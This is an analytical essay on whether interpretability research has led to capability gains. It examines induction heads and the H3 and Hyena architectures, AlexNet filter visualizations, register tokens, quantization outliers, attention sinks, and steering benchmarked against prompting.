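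If the text contains A B and later A again, the pair of heads predicts B. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training. The mechanism needs two layers because the attention logit $z_{ij}$ depends only on the activations at positions $i$ and $j$. In the first layer, those activations contain nothing about the token at $j-1$, so a head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

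*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) built on an earlier Anthropic paper that had traced this circuit through the weights of a small model. Large models were too complicated to trace this way, so the team defined induction heads by their behaviour. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had come next the first time and made that token more likely. The team saw signs that GPT-2 produced this behaviour through a different mechanism based on its position codes.

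### How much the heads explain

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on average, at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, never showed much improvement.

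To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the team changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it:

$$k_j' = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ to a value between 0 and 1. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier. The team also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In those without feed-forward layers, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

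They ran no such removals on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion weights. The number of heads grows roughly as the cube root of the number of weights $N$, and the compute for testing each head grows as $N$, so the compute for testing every head grows roughly as $N^{4/3}$. A model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much. For large models, the claim that induction heads produce *most* in-context learning rests mainly on timing, and other circuits that combine several heads may form at the same time. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-weight model also performed more abstract tasks, such as matching words between English, French and German. This makes a wider role plausible, but the examples cover only a few tasks.

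*Some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes another problem. Some heads in the smallest version of GPT-2 depend heavily on context but score low on the test for induction heads, so models must use context in other ways too. Still, the Anthropic study was broader than most of its kind. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, though they trained each only once.

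Matching and copying are useful to someone designing a new architecture if they help a model predict text, even if they don't account for most in-context learning. A designer can test whether they help by giving the ability to a network that lacks it.

### State space models and the recall test

The Stanford group was trying to replace attention, whose cost grows with the square of the text's length. Their candidate was the state space model, which updates a running state $x_i$ from each input $u_i$ and reads off an output $y_i$:

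$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i .$$

This resembles an LSTM, but the update is linear and the matrices are the same at every position. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs so far, and each weight depends only on how far back the input is. A fast Fourier transform can compute all these sums at once, in time that grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, so training can run in parallel. Generating the next token requires only the latest state.

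The equations are standard in control theory, and none of this work came from studying transformers. In 2020, Albert Gu, Tri Dao and others published HiPPO, a mathematical method for choosing $A$ so that the state summarizes the whole history as a combination of polynomials. Models built on it did well on audio and other long signals but trailed transformers on language.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the cause with two toy tasks. In the first, named after induction heads, a special marker appears in a sequence of random tokens. The marker appears again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In the second, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and must answer "2". Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did much worse than attention. Fu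 and colleagues concluded that the existing designs could not reliably store a token after a particular event or compare tokens at different positions.

Their new layer, H3, supplies both abilities. It computes queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, as attention does, and combines them as

$$Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and each SSM is a state space model. In the example, the shift model delays the keys, so that the key for "a" arrives at the position of "2". Multiplying by $V$ then lets the value for "2" through because the token before it was "a". The diagonal model keeps that value for the rest of the sequence. At the final "a", multiplying by $Q$ releases it. The delay does the job of the previous-token head, and the two multiplications do the matching.

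Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of OpenWebText, all with the same settings. They also trained hybrids that use attention in two layers and a state space design in the rest.

| Layer | Induction task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | | |
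| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | |

On its own, H3 removed 3.0 of the 3.4 points of perplexity that separated GSS from the transformer. Bad luck or slightly worse settings are unlikely to explain such a large gain. But H3 differs from the older layers in several ways at once, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from recall. The toy tasks also rank the older designs wrongly, since S4D beats GSS on both but does worse on real text.

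The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by one point, which surprised H3's designers. But the GSS hybrid, built from a layer that barely beat random guessing on the induction task, beat the transformer by 0.8 points. Designing the layer around recall therefore improved the hybrid by only 0.2 points, or about 0.01 nats of loss. Wen and colleagues lowered loss by more than three times as much just by tuning two of AdamW's settings, though on a different model.

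Fu and colleagues scaled up the H3 hybrid, not the pure version. With 2.7 billion weights, it reached a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, an open transformer of the same size. The lead was similar in relative terms at 125 million weights (8.8 against 9.4) and smaller at 1.3 billion (6.0 against 6.2). These comparisons are weaker evidence than the ones on OpenWebText, because other people trained GPT-Neo and may have tuned it less well.

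The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. This speed counts as a capability advance, but it comes from the recurrent form of the state space layers, which predates H3. Training at this scale also depended on FlashConv, a faster way to compute the long sums on graphics chips, which the group developed by studying where those chips lose time moving data.

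### Hyena

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023), which shares three authors with H3, generalized the design. It started from evidence that attention uses only a small part of its capacity when it processes language, citing the induction-heads paper and H3. If matching and copying make up much of what attention contributes, an operation that needs less compute might be able to replace it.

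They used recall and induction tasks to identify three properties that such a replacement should have. What the layer does to its input should depend on the input, any position should be able to influence any later one, and the number of weights shouldn't grow in proportion to the length of the text. Their layer, Hyena, alternates between two cheap steps:

$$z^{1} = v, \qquad z^{\,n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t .$$

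Here $v$ and each $x^n$ are projections of the input, like the queries and keys in attention. The convolution $h^n * z^n$ mixes in earlier positions with weights that depend on distance, and multiplying by $x^n_t$ makes the result depend on the current token. If state space models supply the filters $h^n$, applying these two steps once gives a GSS layer and applying them twice gives H3. Hyena can apply them more times and uses a small neural network to produce the filters.

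H3 had already scored almost perfectly on the original toy tasks, so they could show little further improvement. Poli and colleagues made the tasks harder by using larger vocabularies and sequences of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. They used the harder tasks to choose among ways of producing the filters, and Hyena beat the alternatives by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest settings. This was trial and error, using a test chosen partly through interpretability. Training one of the OpenWebText models above takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, while researchers can use a toy task to reject a bad design with a tiny model and no real text.

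On the Pile, a Hyena model with 335 million weights matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% fewer operations. The compute-equivalent gain is $1/0.8$, or 1.25, which falls between Gundlach and colleagues' figures for SwiGLU and rotary position encoding, although the models and texts differ. Hyena's speed advantage grew with the length of the text, from twice as fast as a highly optimized version of attention on 8,000 tokens to a hundred times as fast on 64,000. Unlike the best H3 models, Hyena used no attention layers. The language tests stopped below a billion weights, so the compute gain may not hold at larger scale.

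H3 and Hyena are almost certainly the two exceptions Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. According to Chan's comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, H3 was the architecture that had caused the alarm on Twitter before the 2023 post. The evidence for Hyena is less direct. It builds on H3 and credits the same Anthropic paper, and a commenter under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* gave it as an example of capability work inspired by transformer-circuits research. If this is right, the exceptions are two steps in one research programme with overlapping authors, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than two unrelated cases would be.

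### Whether the designs needed the finding

The designers thought interpretability had helped them. Fu and colleagues wrote that work on the mechanisms inside transformers had informed the design of H3 and their choice of toy tasks. The Hyena paper's acknowledgements, quoted in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, go further and say that the work "would not have been possible without" contributions that include research on the mechanisms of transformers. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the influence is also visible in the method, since both groups used induction tasks to find what was missing and to check whether they had fixed it.

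Most of the ideas behind H3 were older, however. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for associative recall. Of the two toy tasks, associative recall is closer to what an induction head does, because the model has to match whichever key it is given, while the task named after induction heads always uses the same marker. H3's form was loosely based on linear attention, a 2020 method that keeps a running sum over keys and values instead of comparing every pair of positions. The multiplications in H3 also resemble the gates in LSTMs. The Stanford group was already doing its own research on state space models, since three of the researchers behind H3 had worked on HiPPO.

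The interpretability finding therefore mainly gave the group a reason to focus on recall. Many toy tasks existed, and a designer had no obvious way to tell which mattered for language. Olsson and colleagues had argued that one simple operation accounts for much of what transformers do with context, and had shown which steps it requires. H3 came out less than ten months after their paper, which is consistent with this argument having sped up the work.

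The timing also makes it uncertain whether H3 depended on the discovery of induction heads. GSS, an earlier attempt to adapt state space models to language, appeared only in 2022, so other researchers had had little time to diagnose its weaknesses. Someone comparing its predictions with a transformer's could have noticed that it failed to repeat names from earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues saw this kind of pattern when they compared predictions, token by token, from before and after induction heads formed, which requires only a model's outputs. Such an error analysis, together with the 2016 task, would probably have led to something like H3, perhaps a year or two later. Nobody can test this estimate, but the discovery of induction heads seems to have sped up H3's design without being essential to it.

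### Mamba and hybrid models

H3 and Hyena matter much more if the lessons their designers drew from induction heads also shaped later models. Both still mix positions with fixed filters, so how strongly one position contributes to another depends on the distance between them until a separate multiplication adjusts the result. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, identifies this fixed behaviour as the main limitation that remained after researchers simplified the earlier designs. Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, removes the restriction by letting parts of the state update depend on the current token, so the model can store one token and ignore the next. Gu and Dao tested it on an induction task, among others. Simran Arora and colleagues continued the work on recall, and Potts names their design, Based, alongside H3 as an improvement that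 followed from the discovery of induction heads.

The recall test thus stayed in use longer than the layer that first used it. But the groups that adopted it may have used it to shape their designs or only to confirm that the designs worked. The basic weakness that Mamba addressed could also be seen from the equations. If $A$ and $B$ are the same at every position, the state update can't treat an important token differently from an unimportant one. This supports Chan's doubts about how much credit interpretability deserves for Mamba.

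Chan was more sceptical about scale. He commented under the case study that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of these cases had led to a real advance, least of all one that persisted with scaling. The post predicted that architectures like H3 were unlikely to become the state of the art. That prediction now needs some qualification, because by 2025 some open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and IBM's Granite 4.0, used linear attention or state space models in most layers and ordinary attention in the rest. Others, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, used attention throughout.

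Hybrids are poor evidence for the influence of induction heads, though. Mixing the two kinds of layer predates H3. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors of GSS had already found that adding attention improved their model. An attention layer can retrieve any earlier token directly, so the other layers in a hybrid no longer have to be good at recall. That would explain why H3's advantage over GSS fell from 3.0 points of perplexity to 0.2 once each model had two attention layers. If so, the recall ability that H3's designers took from the study of induction heads matters most in models without attention, and the hybrids that developers have adopted get much of that ability from attention.

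## Improvements traced to vision features, activation outliers and attention sinks

H3's designers could borrow from a circuit that other people had worked out step by step. Most other improvements that people credit to interpretability began with less understanding of the network. Researchers noticed something odd inside it, such as a few enormous activations, and changed the design or how the model runs. Some of these changes are now part of widely used software and models, so they are a harder test of the 2023 claim than H3 is.

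### AlexNet's first two layers

AlexNet, an image network, won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The winning entry's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) complained in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that nobody knew why such networks worked so well, which left trial and error as the only way to improve them. They built a tool to show which parts of an image cause a given activation.

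AlexNet's lower layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Pooling then keeps only the largest response in each small region. To explain one activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the network backward to the pixels. To reverse the pooling, they used a record of where each surviving value had come from. In their own network, second-layer units responded to corners and edges, and fourth-layer units to things like dogs' faces and birds' legs. One fifth-layer unit responded to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and running the network backward showed that it was detecting the grass in the background.

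Zeiler and Fergus found that AlexNet's first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between. The second layer showed aliasing, the false patterns that come from sampling too coarsely. AlexNet moved its first filters 4 pixels at a time, so stripes that repeated more often than every 8 pixels looked like coarser stripes that weren't in the image. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) recounts that the pictures also showed many inactive units in these two layers. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them 2 pixels at a time.

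A single network with the new first layer had an error of 16.5% on the validation images, against 18.1% for Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet. The visualizations may not account for all of that gain. Zeiler and Fergus had also restored connections that AlexNet's inventors had left out of three later layers to split the network across two chips, and they didn't test the changes separately. The new first layer also uses about 1.6 times as many multiplications, because it applies filters 0.4 times the size at about four times as many positions. They then tried other layer sizes, and widening those three later layers lowered the error to 16.0%.

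Anyone trying to improve AlexNet would probably have varied the size and spacing of its filters eventually. Zoph and Le's automated search later included filter size among the settings it varied. But one training run took Zeiler and Fergus about 12 days on a graphics chip, so a picture that suggested which setting to change, and in which direction, could have saved them weeks.

Their best combination of networks reached 14.8%, a record that entrants in the 2013 competition soon beat. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the tool gave no sharp, recognizable pictures for the higher layers of another network. AlexNet's faults were in the first two layers, where the pictures are easiest to read.

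### Checkerboards in generated images

By 2016, many networks that generate images left a faint checkerboard pattern in them, which was most noticeable in strong colours. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced it to deconvolution, the operation that these networks used to enlarge a small image. Each point of the small image paints a square of the larger one, and the squares can overlap unevenly. Suppose that, along one line, each point paints 3 pixels and the next point starts 2 pixels further on. The pixels then receive

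$$1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 2,\ \dots$$

coats of paint. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so some pixels get four coats and others get one. A network can in principle learn weights that even this out, but in practice it rarely manages to do so completely.

Odena and colleagues enlarged the image by repeating each pixel and then applied an ordinary convolution. They saw patterns on two scales when the last two layers used deconvolution. The coarser pattern disappeared when only the last layer used it, and both disappeared when neither layer did.

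This explanation is complete, but it doesn't depend on anything a network has learned, since the checkerboards appeared even with random, untrained weights. Someone could work out the cause from the architecture with pencil and paper, so the discovery fits the definition of a high-level insight better than that of interpretability. Experience with trained networks may still have helped, because people who visualize features already knew that gradients contain similar fine-grained noise, and the backward pass through a convolution is itself a deconvolution.

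Odena and colleagues showed images rather than benchmark scores and left fuller tests to later papers. In a small trial, *gan resize convolution*, one developer found that the new method gave more natural images, but that the difference became less obvious as training went on. The parts of the idea also already existed. Odena and colleagues cite a 2014 student project for the uneven overlap, and similar ways of enlarging images had worked well in programs that sharpen photographs. Olah has nonetheless rated this case the best candidate for a capability gain from interpretability.

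### Register tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Meta's DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, did well on most tasks but surprisingly badly with LOST, a program that finds objects using a network's internal maps of an image. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues investigated why in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) and found isolated bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often on plain background.

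The activation vectors at these spots had roughly ten times the usual norm, or length. Most patches had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These outliers emerged about a third of the way through training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time from outliers. When the task was to identify the type of aircraft in the whole picture, accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary tokens and 79.1% with outliers. They concluded that the model had learned to overwrite patches that contain little information and use them as working space for facts about the whole image.

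They therefore gave the model extra tokens, usually four, to use as working space, and called them registers. Registers carry no part of the image, are discarded at the end, and add less than 2% to the computation. With registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches, and a classifier could identify the aircraft from a register almost as well as it had from an outlier patch (71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3%). The table gives results before and after the change for three models.

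| Model | ImageNet accuracy, % | Image segmentation score | Object discovery with LOST, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |

The gain is large on object discovery, the task that exposed the problem, and small elsewhere. Even with registers, DINOv2 stayed below the older DINO's 61.9% on that task. OpenCLIP got slightly worse at it with registers, apparently because its outliers hardly affected the activations that LOST uses.

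As Darcet and colleagues acknowledge, the Memory Transformer of 2020 had already improved a translation model by adding the same kind of token as their registers. Their analysis gave a reason to try the idea on images. They didn't work out how a network produces the outliers, or which aspects of training cause them.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) identifies the neurons that create the outliers and edits their activations while the model runs, which imitates registers without retraining. This is one of the few cases in which a more detailed understanding led to a more convenient fix. How many models need either fix depends partly on what counts as an outlier. Darcet and colleagues picked their cutoff of 150 by hand, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of tokens in each model, so some tokens count as outliers even in a model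 that doesn't have the problem.

### Outliers and low-precision arithmetic

Large language models also produce extreme activations, which interfere with a standard way of saving memory. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits. The usual 8-bit method scales a set of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds:

$$x_{\text{8-bit}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max|x|}\right).$$

The values 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 become 25, 64 and 127. If the set also contains 60, these three values become 0, 1 and 2, losing most of their information.

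By 2022, 8-bit methods worked on small transformers but failed on large ones. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that the plain method raised the perplexity of a model with 13 billion weights from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 8-bit version of a model half the size. They then looked at the activations. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same 6 dimensions (positions in the list of activations).

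Setting these few dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing the same number of dimensions at random raised it by about 0.1%. LLM.int8() therefore uses 16-bit arithmetic for any dimension with a value of 6 or more and 8-bit arithmetic for the rest, which hold over 99.9% of the values. Perplexity returned to 12.45, and the model needed about half as much memory. A server with eight consumer graphics chips could then run a model with 175 billion weights, up from 66 billion. Dettmers and colleagues added the method to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run open models. The method can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights, but those usually fit in memory without it.

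*SmoothQuant* (2022) uses the same pattern without mixing two kinds of arithmetic. The method divides each activation channel (another name for a dimension) by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching weights by it, so the product doesn't change. *PTQ4VM* (2024) gives the usual choice of factor as

$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{\max|X_j|}{\max|W_j|}},$$

where $X_j$ are the activations in channel $j$ and $W_j$ are the weights that multiply them. Suppose a channel's activations reach 64 and its weights reach 1. Then $s_j$ is 8, and after the change both reach 8. The weights can absorb some of the difficulty because they have no comparable outliers of their own. Developers compute the factors in advance from sample text, so the model does no extra work when it runs.

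SmoothQuant depends on outliers staying in fixed channels. *SmoothQuant+* (2023) confirms that they do, and that they are often 100 times as large as other activations. But *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024) reports that SmoothQuant fails at 4 bits because some outliers appear outside the usual channels, the outliers in the sample text don't always match those in new text, and the weights can't absorb as much at such low precision.

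Newer methods add a rotation, which mixes the channels so that a spike in one spreads over all of them. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. Such a rotation spreads out a spike wherever it occurs, so it relies less on knowing where the outliers are. *SmoothRot* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) combined rotations with SmoothQuant's scaling and closed roughly 10–30% of the remaining gap between 4-bit and 16-bit models.

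Developers would almost certainly have noticed the problem, because their compressed models stopped working. Dettmers and colleagues cite several earlier reports of outliers, including in BERT, and two quantization methods that other groups developed at the same time. One of these, ZeroQuant, scaled smaller groups of numbers separately, which limits how many values one outlier can spoil. It lost no accuracy on a model with 20 billion weights. Studying the outliers shaped the design of LLM.int8() and probably let it reach 175 billion weights sooner, but 8-bit models would have arrived without that research.

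LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant use only the outliers' size and location, so neither method required knowing what the outliers were for. Earlier work had linked them to normalization layers and to how often words occur in the training text. They aren't specific to attention, since *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) studies outlier channels in Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head can't ignore every token. If four tokens each have a logit of 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, even if none of them is relevant. Now add a fifth token with a logit of 3. Since $e^3$ is about 20.1, its weight is

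$$\frac{20.1}{20.1 + 4} \approx 0.83,$$

and the other four get about 0.04 each. If the fifth token's value is close to zero, the head now contributes very little. Trained language models often use the first few tokens of a text in this way, whatever those tokens are. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called them attention sinks.

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks while working on another problem. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by one of the discoverers, the work began during an internship at Meta, with the aim of keeping a chatbot running through a conversation longer than any text in its training. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the store grows with the conversation. The obvious remedy, keeping only the most recent ones, failed.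 When the researchers kept the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B, an open Meta model, reached 5,158 on a long book. Performance collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out.

The example above shows why. Without the fifth token, the weights of the other four rise from 0.04 to 0.25, so the head adds six times as much of their values. Xiao and colleagues looked at the average attention in each layer and found that most layers attended heavily to the start of the text. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. The damage varied between models, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90 when it lost its first tokens.

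The method, called StreamingLLM, let models process 4 million tokens without breaking down. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the only existing method that worked, which recomputed the whole window for every new token. The model still can't use anything that has dropped out of the window. Intel added StreamingLLM to its software in October 2023, followed by Hugging Face in December and NVIDIA in January 2024.

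### Building the sink into the model

Keeping four tokens is a workaround for existing models, but a developer who trains a new model can provide a sink from the start. Evan Miller had proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so the attention weights no longer have to sum to 1. Xiao and colleagues compared his version with their own, which puts a learned sink token at the start of every training text. They trained small models with 160 million parameters and measured perplexity while keeping different numbers of initial tokens.

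| Model | None kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Miller's softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The learned sink simplified streaming in this test because the model needed to keep only one token, but it didn't lower perplexity when the model kept four. Miller's version still relied on several of the first tokens.

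OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a design between the two, in the first open large language models that OpenAI had released since GPT-2. Each head learns a number $b$, and its attention weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{z_{im}}}.$$

With $b = 0$, this is Miller's formula. With $b = 3$, the four irrelevant tokens again get about 0.04 each, and the remaining 0.83 goes to no token. The larger model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so the change adds only 2,304 numbers to a model with 117 billion weights. It may be especially useful in this architecture because half of the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so in a long text they can't use the first tokens as a sink.

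MIT HAN Lab says that OpenAI explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the model card only calls the bias "similar to" both Miller's proposal and attention sinks, with a citation for each. The card doesn't compare the models with and without the bias, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the change helped. MIT HAN Lab speculates that the built-in sink may also help the models run with 4-bit weights, since sinks and extreme activations tend to occur together, but this is untested.

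Researchers working on Alibaba's Qwen models removed sinks another way. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), they multiplied the output of attention by a gate computed from the current token. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing, so it doesn't need a sink. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sinks. The researchers attribute the performance gain to two effects. The gate adds a nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications that would otherwise amount to one, and its values are mostly small, which filters the output differently for each token. This filtering also removes the sinks, but their removal may not be what improved performance.

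They reached these conclusions by comparing gates in several places, which is closer to Shazeer's tests of gated layers than to deriving a design from a known mechanism. Still, people who build models now take sinks into account in their designs. Xiangming Gu, who studies sinks at Google DeepMind and the National University of Singapore, cites gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next as examples.

Research since 2023 has also explained sinks in more detail. In experiments that MIT HAN Lab summarizes, models didn't form sinks when their attention weights didn't have to sum to 1, which supports the argument about the softmax. Other work suggests that sinks are useful because they limit how much information from different positions mixes in a deep network. About 80% of the attention heads in the largest Llama 3.1 model have sinks.

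*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in the smallest GPT-2. One is the query bias, a fixed list of numbers that the model adds to every query. Setting it to zero greatly weakens the sink. This work comes much closer to reconstructing the computation, but it covers one small model, and other models may form sinks differently. It also came out after gpt-oss.

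### Anomalies and explanations

Potts lists Zeiler and Fergus's network and the register tokens among the clear successes of interpretability. He treats outliers and sinks as examples of the informal analysis that he also counts as interpretability. The methods differ less than this division suggests. In all these cases, researchers began with something simple, such as a picture of a filter, the size of an activation or an average attention weight. Darcet, Dettmers, Xiao and their colleagues then ran experiments to find out what the odd values did. They studied the internal parts of trained networks, not just loss curves, but they didn't have to reconstruct how the networks compute anything.

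| Case | First sign of a problem | Clearest measured gain | Most detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's filters | None before the visualization | Error from 18.1% to 16.5%, with other changes | Aliasing, given with the fix |
| Checkerboards | Visible patterns in images | None reported on benchmarks | Uneven overlap, given with the fix |
| Registers | Poor object discovery | Object discovery from 35.3% to 55.4% | The neurons responsible, in 2025 |
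| Outliers | 8-bit models failed | About half the memory | Partial |
| Sinks | Perplexity in the thousands | Up to 22.2 times the speed in streaming | Components in one small model, in 2026 |

Engineers would probably have met most of these problems without studying the networks' internals. A developer who compresses a large model or shortens its store of tokens can see from the output that something has gone wrong. The fix for the missing first tokens is also easy to guess, because the model collapses as soon as they are dropped. Registers are less obvious, since a poor score on object discovery doesn't suggest adding blank tokens to the input. AlexNet is the strongest case for examining a network that shows no sign of trouble, because it was the best network of its day and its scores didn't reveal the fault in its first layer.

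Noticing an anomaly often wasn't enough to produce an improvement, though. In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported that attention heads in BERT put a surprising amount of attention on separator tokens and full stops, and suggested that this was a way of doing nothing. Xiao and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation four years later. The observation became a method that software companies adopted only once researchers needed models to handle endless conversations. StreamingLLM therefore came partly from that engineering goal and partly from the habit of plotting attention weights, which interpretability researchers had made common.

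Some of these cases are also related. Sinks in language models and outlier patches in vision transformers both involve a few tokens with unusually large activations, and researchers at Meta found both in the summer of 2023. The outliers that break quantization are somewhat different, because they occur in a few dimensions of almost every token, but Xiao and colleagues connect them to sinks, and later researchers have used artificial sinks to reduce outliers. One could reasonably count registers and sinks as a single discovery when tallying the gains from looking inside trained networks. Both appeared after Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post, so they bear on whether the claim still holds, not on whether it was right at the time.

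## Interpretability methods compared with ordinary ways of improving models

Researchers can test more directly whether developers need to study a network's internals by comparing the scores of a method that uses them and an ordinary method on the same task. The ordinary method is usually prompting (telling the model in words what to do) or fine-tuning (training it further on examples).

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

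A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one token and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled examples sets the direction $w$ and the offset $b$, so that $p$ estimates the probability that a concept is present. Darcet and colleagues used linear classifiers of this kind to find out what DINOv2's outlier patches contained.

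Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of some direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha w .$$

A simple way to find $w$, called difference-in-means, is to average the activations over texts that contain a concept and subtract the average over texts that don't.

Probes and difference-in-means need labelled examples of a concept that someone already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small separate network that turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Training minimizes

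$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0 ,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt list and $\|z\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry of $z$, called a feature, will stand for one recognizable concept. They usually have a language model write a label for each feature, and they can steer the original model by raising a feature's value.

### Steering against prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They took 500 concepts for each layer they studied from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$), and the overall score was

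$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f} .$$

An answer that scores 0 on any of the three criteria gets 0 overall, so a model gets no credit for talking about the Golden Gate Bridge if it ignores the question. The table averages the results for two layers of each model.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
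| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting tied for first on the smaller model and came first by a wide margin on the larger one. It also takes the least work. The result is more believable because the researchers had reasons to want a different one. They had invented ReFT-r1, and one of them, Potts, argues elsewhere that interpretability has contributed a great deal.

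AxBench counts LoReFT, which beat LoRA on both models, as fine-tuning. But *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a 2026 position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, says that interpretability findings inspired the method. If so, LoReFT's result is a modest success for interpretability as a source of ideas, though sparse autoencoders still clearly failed as a tool.

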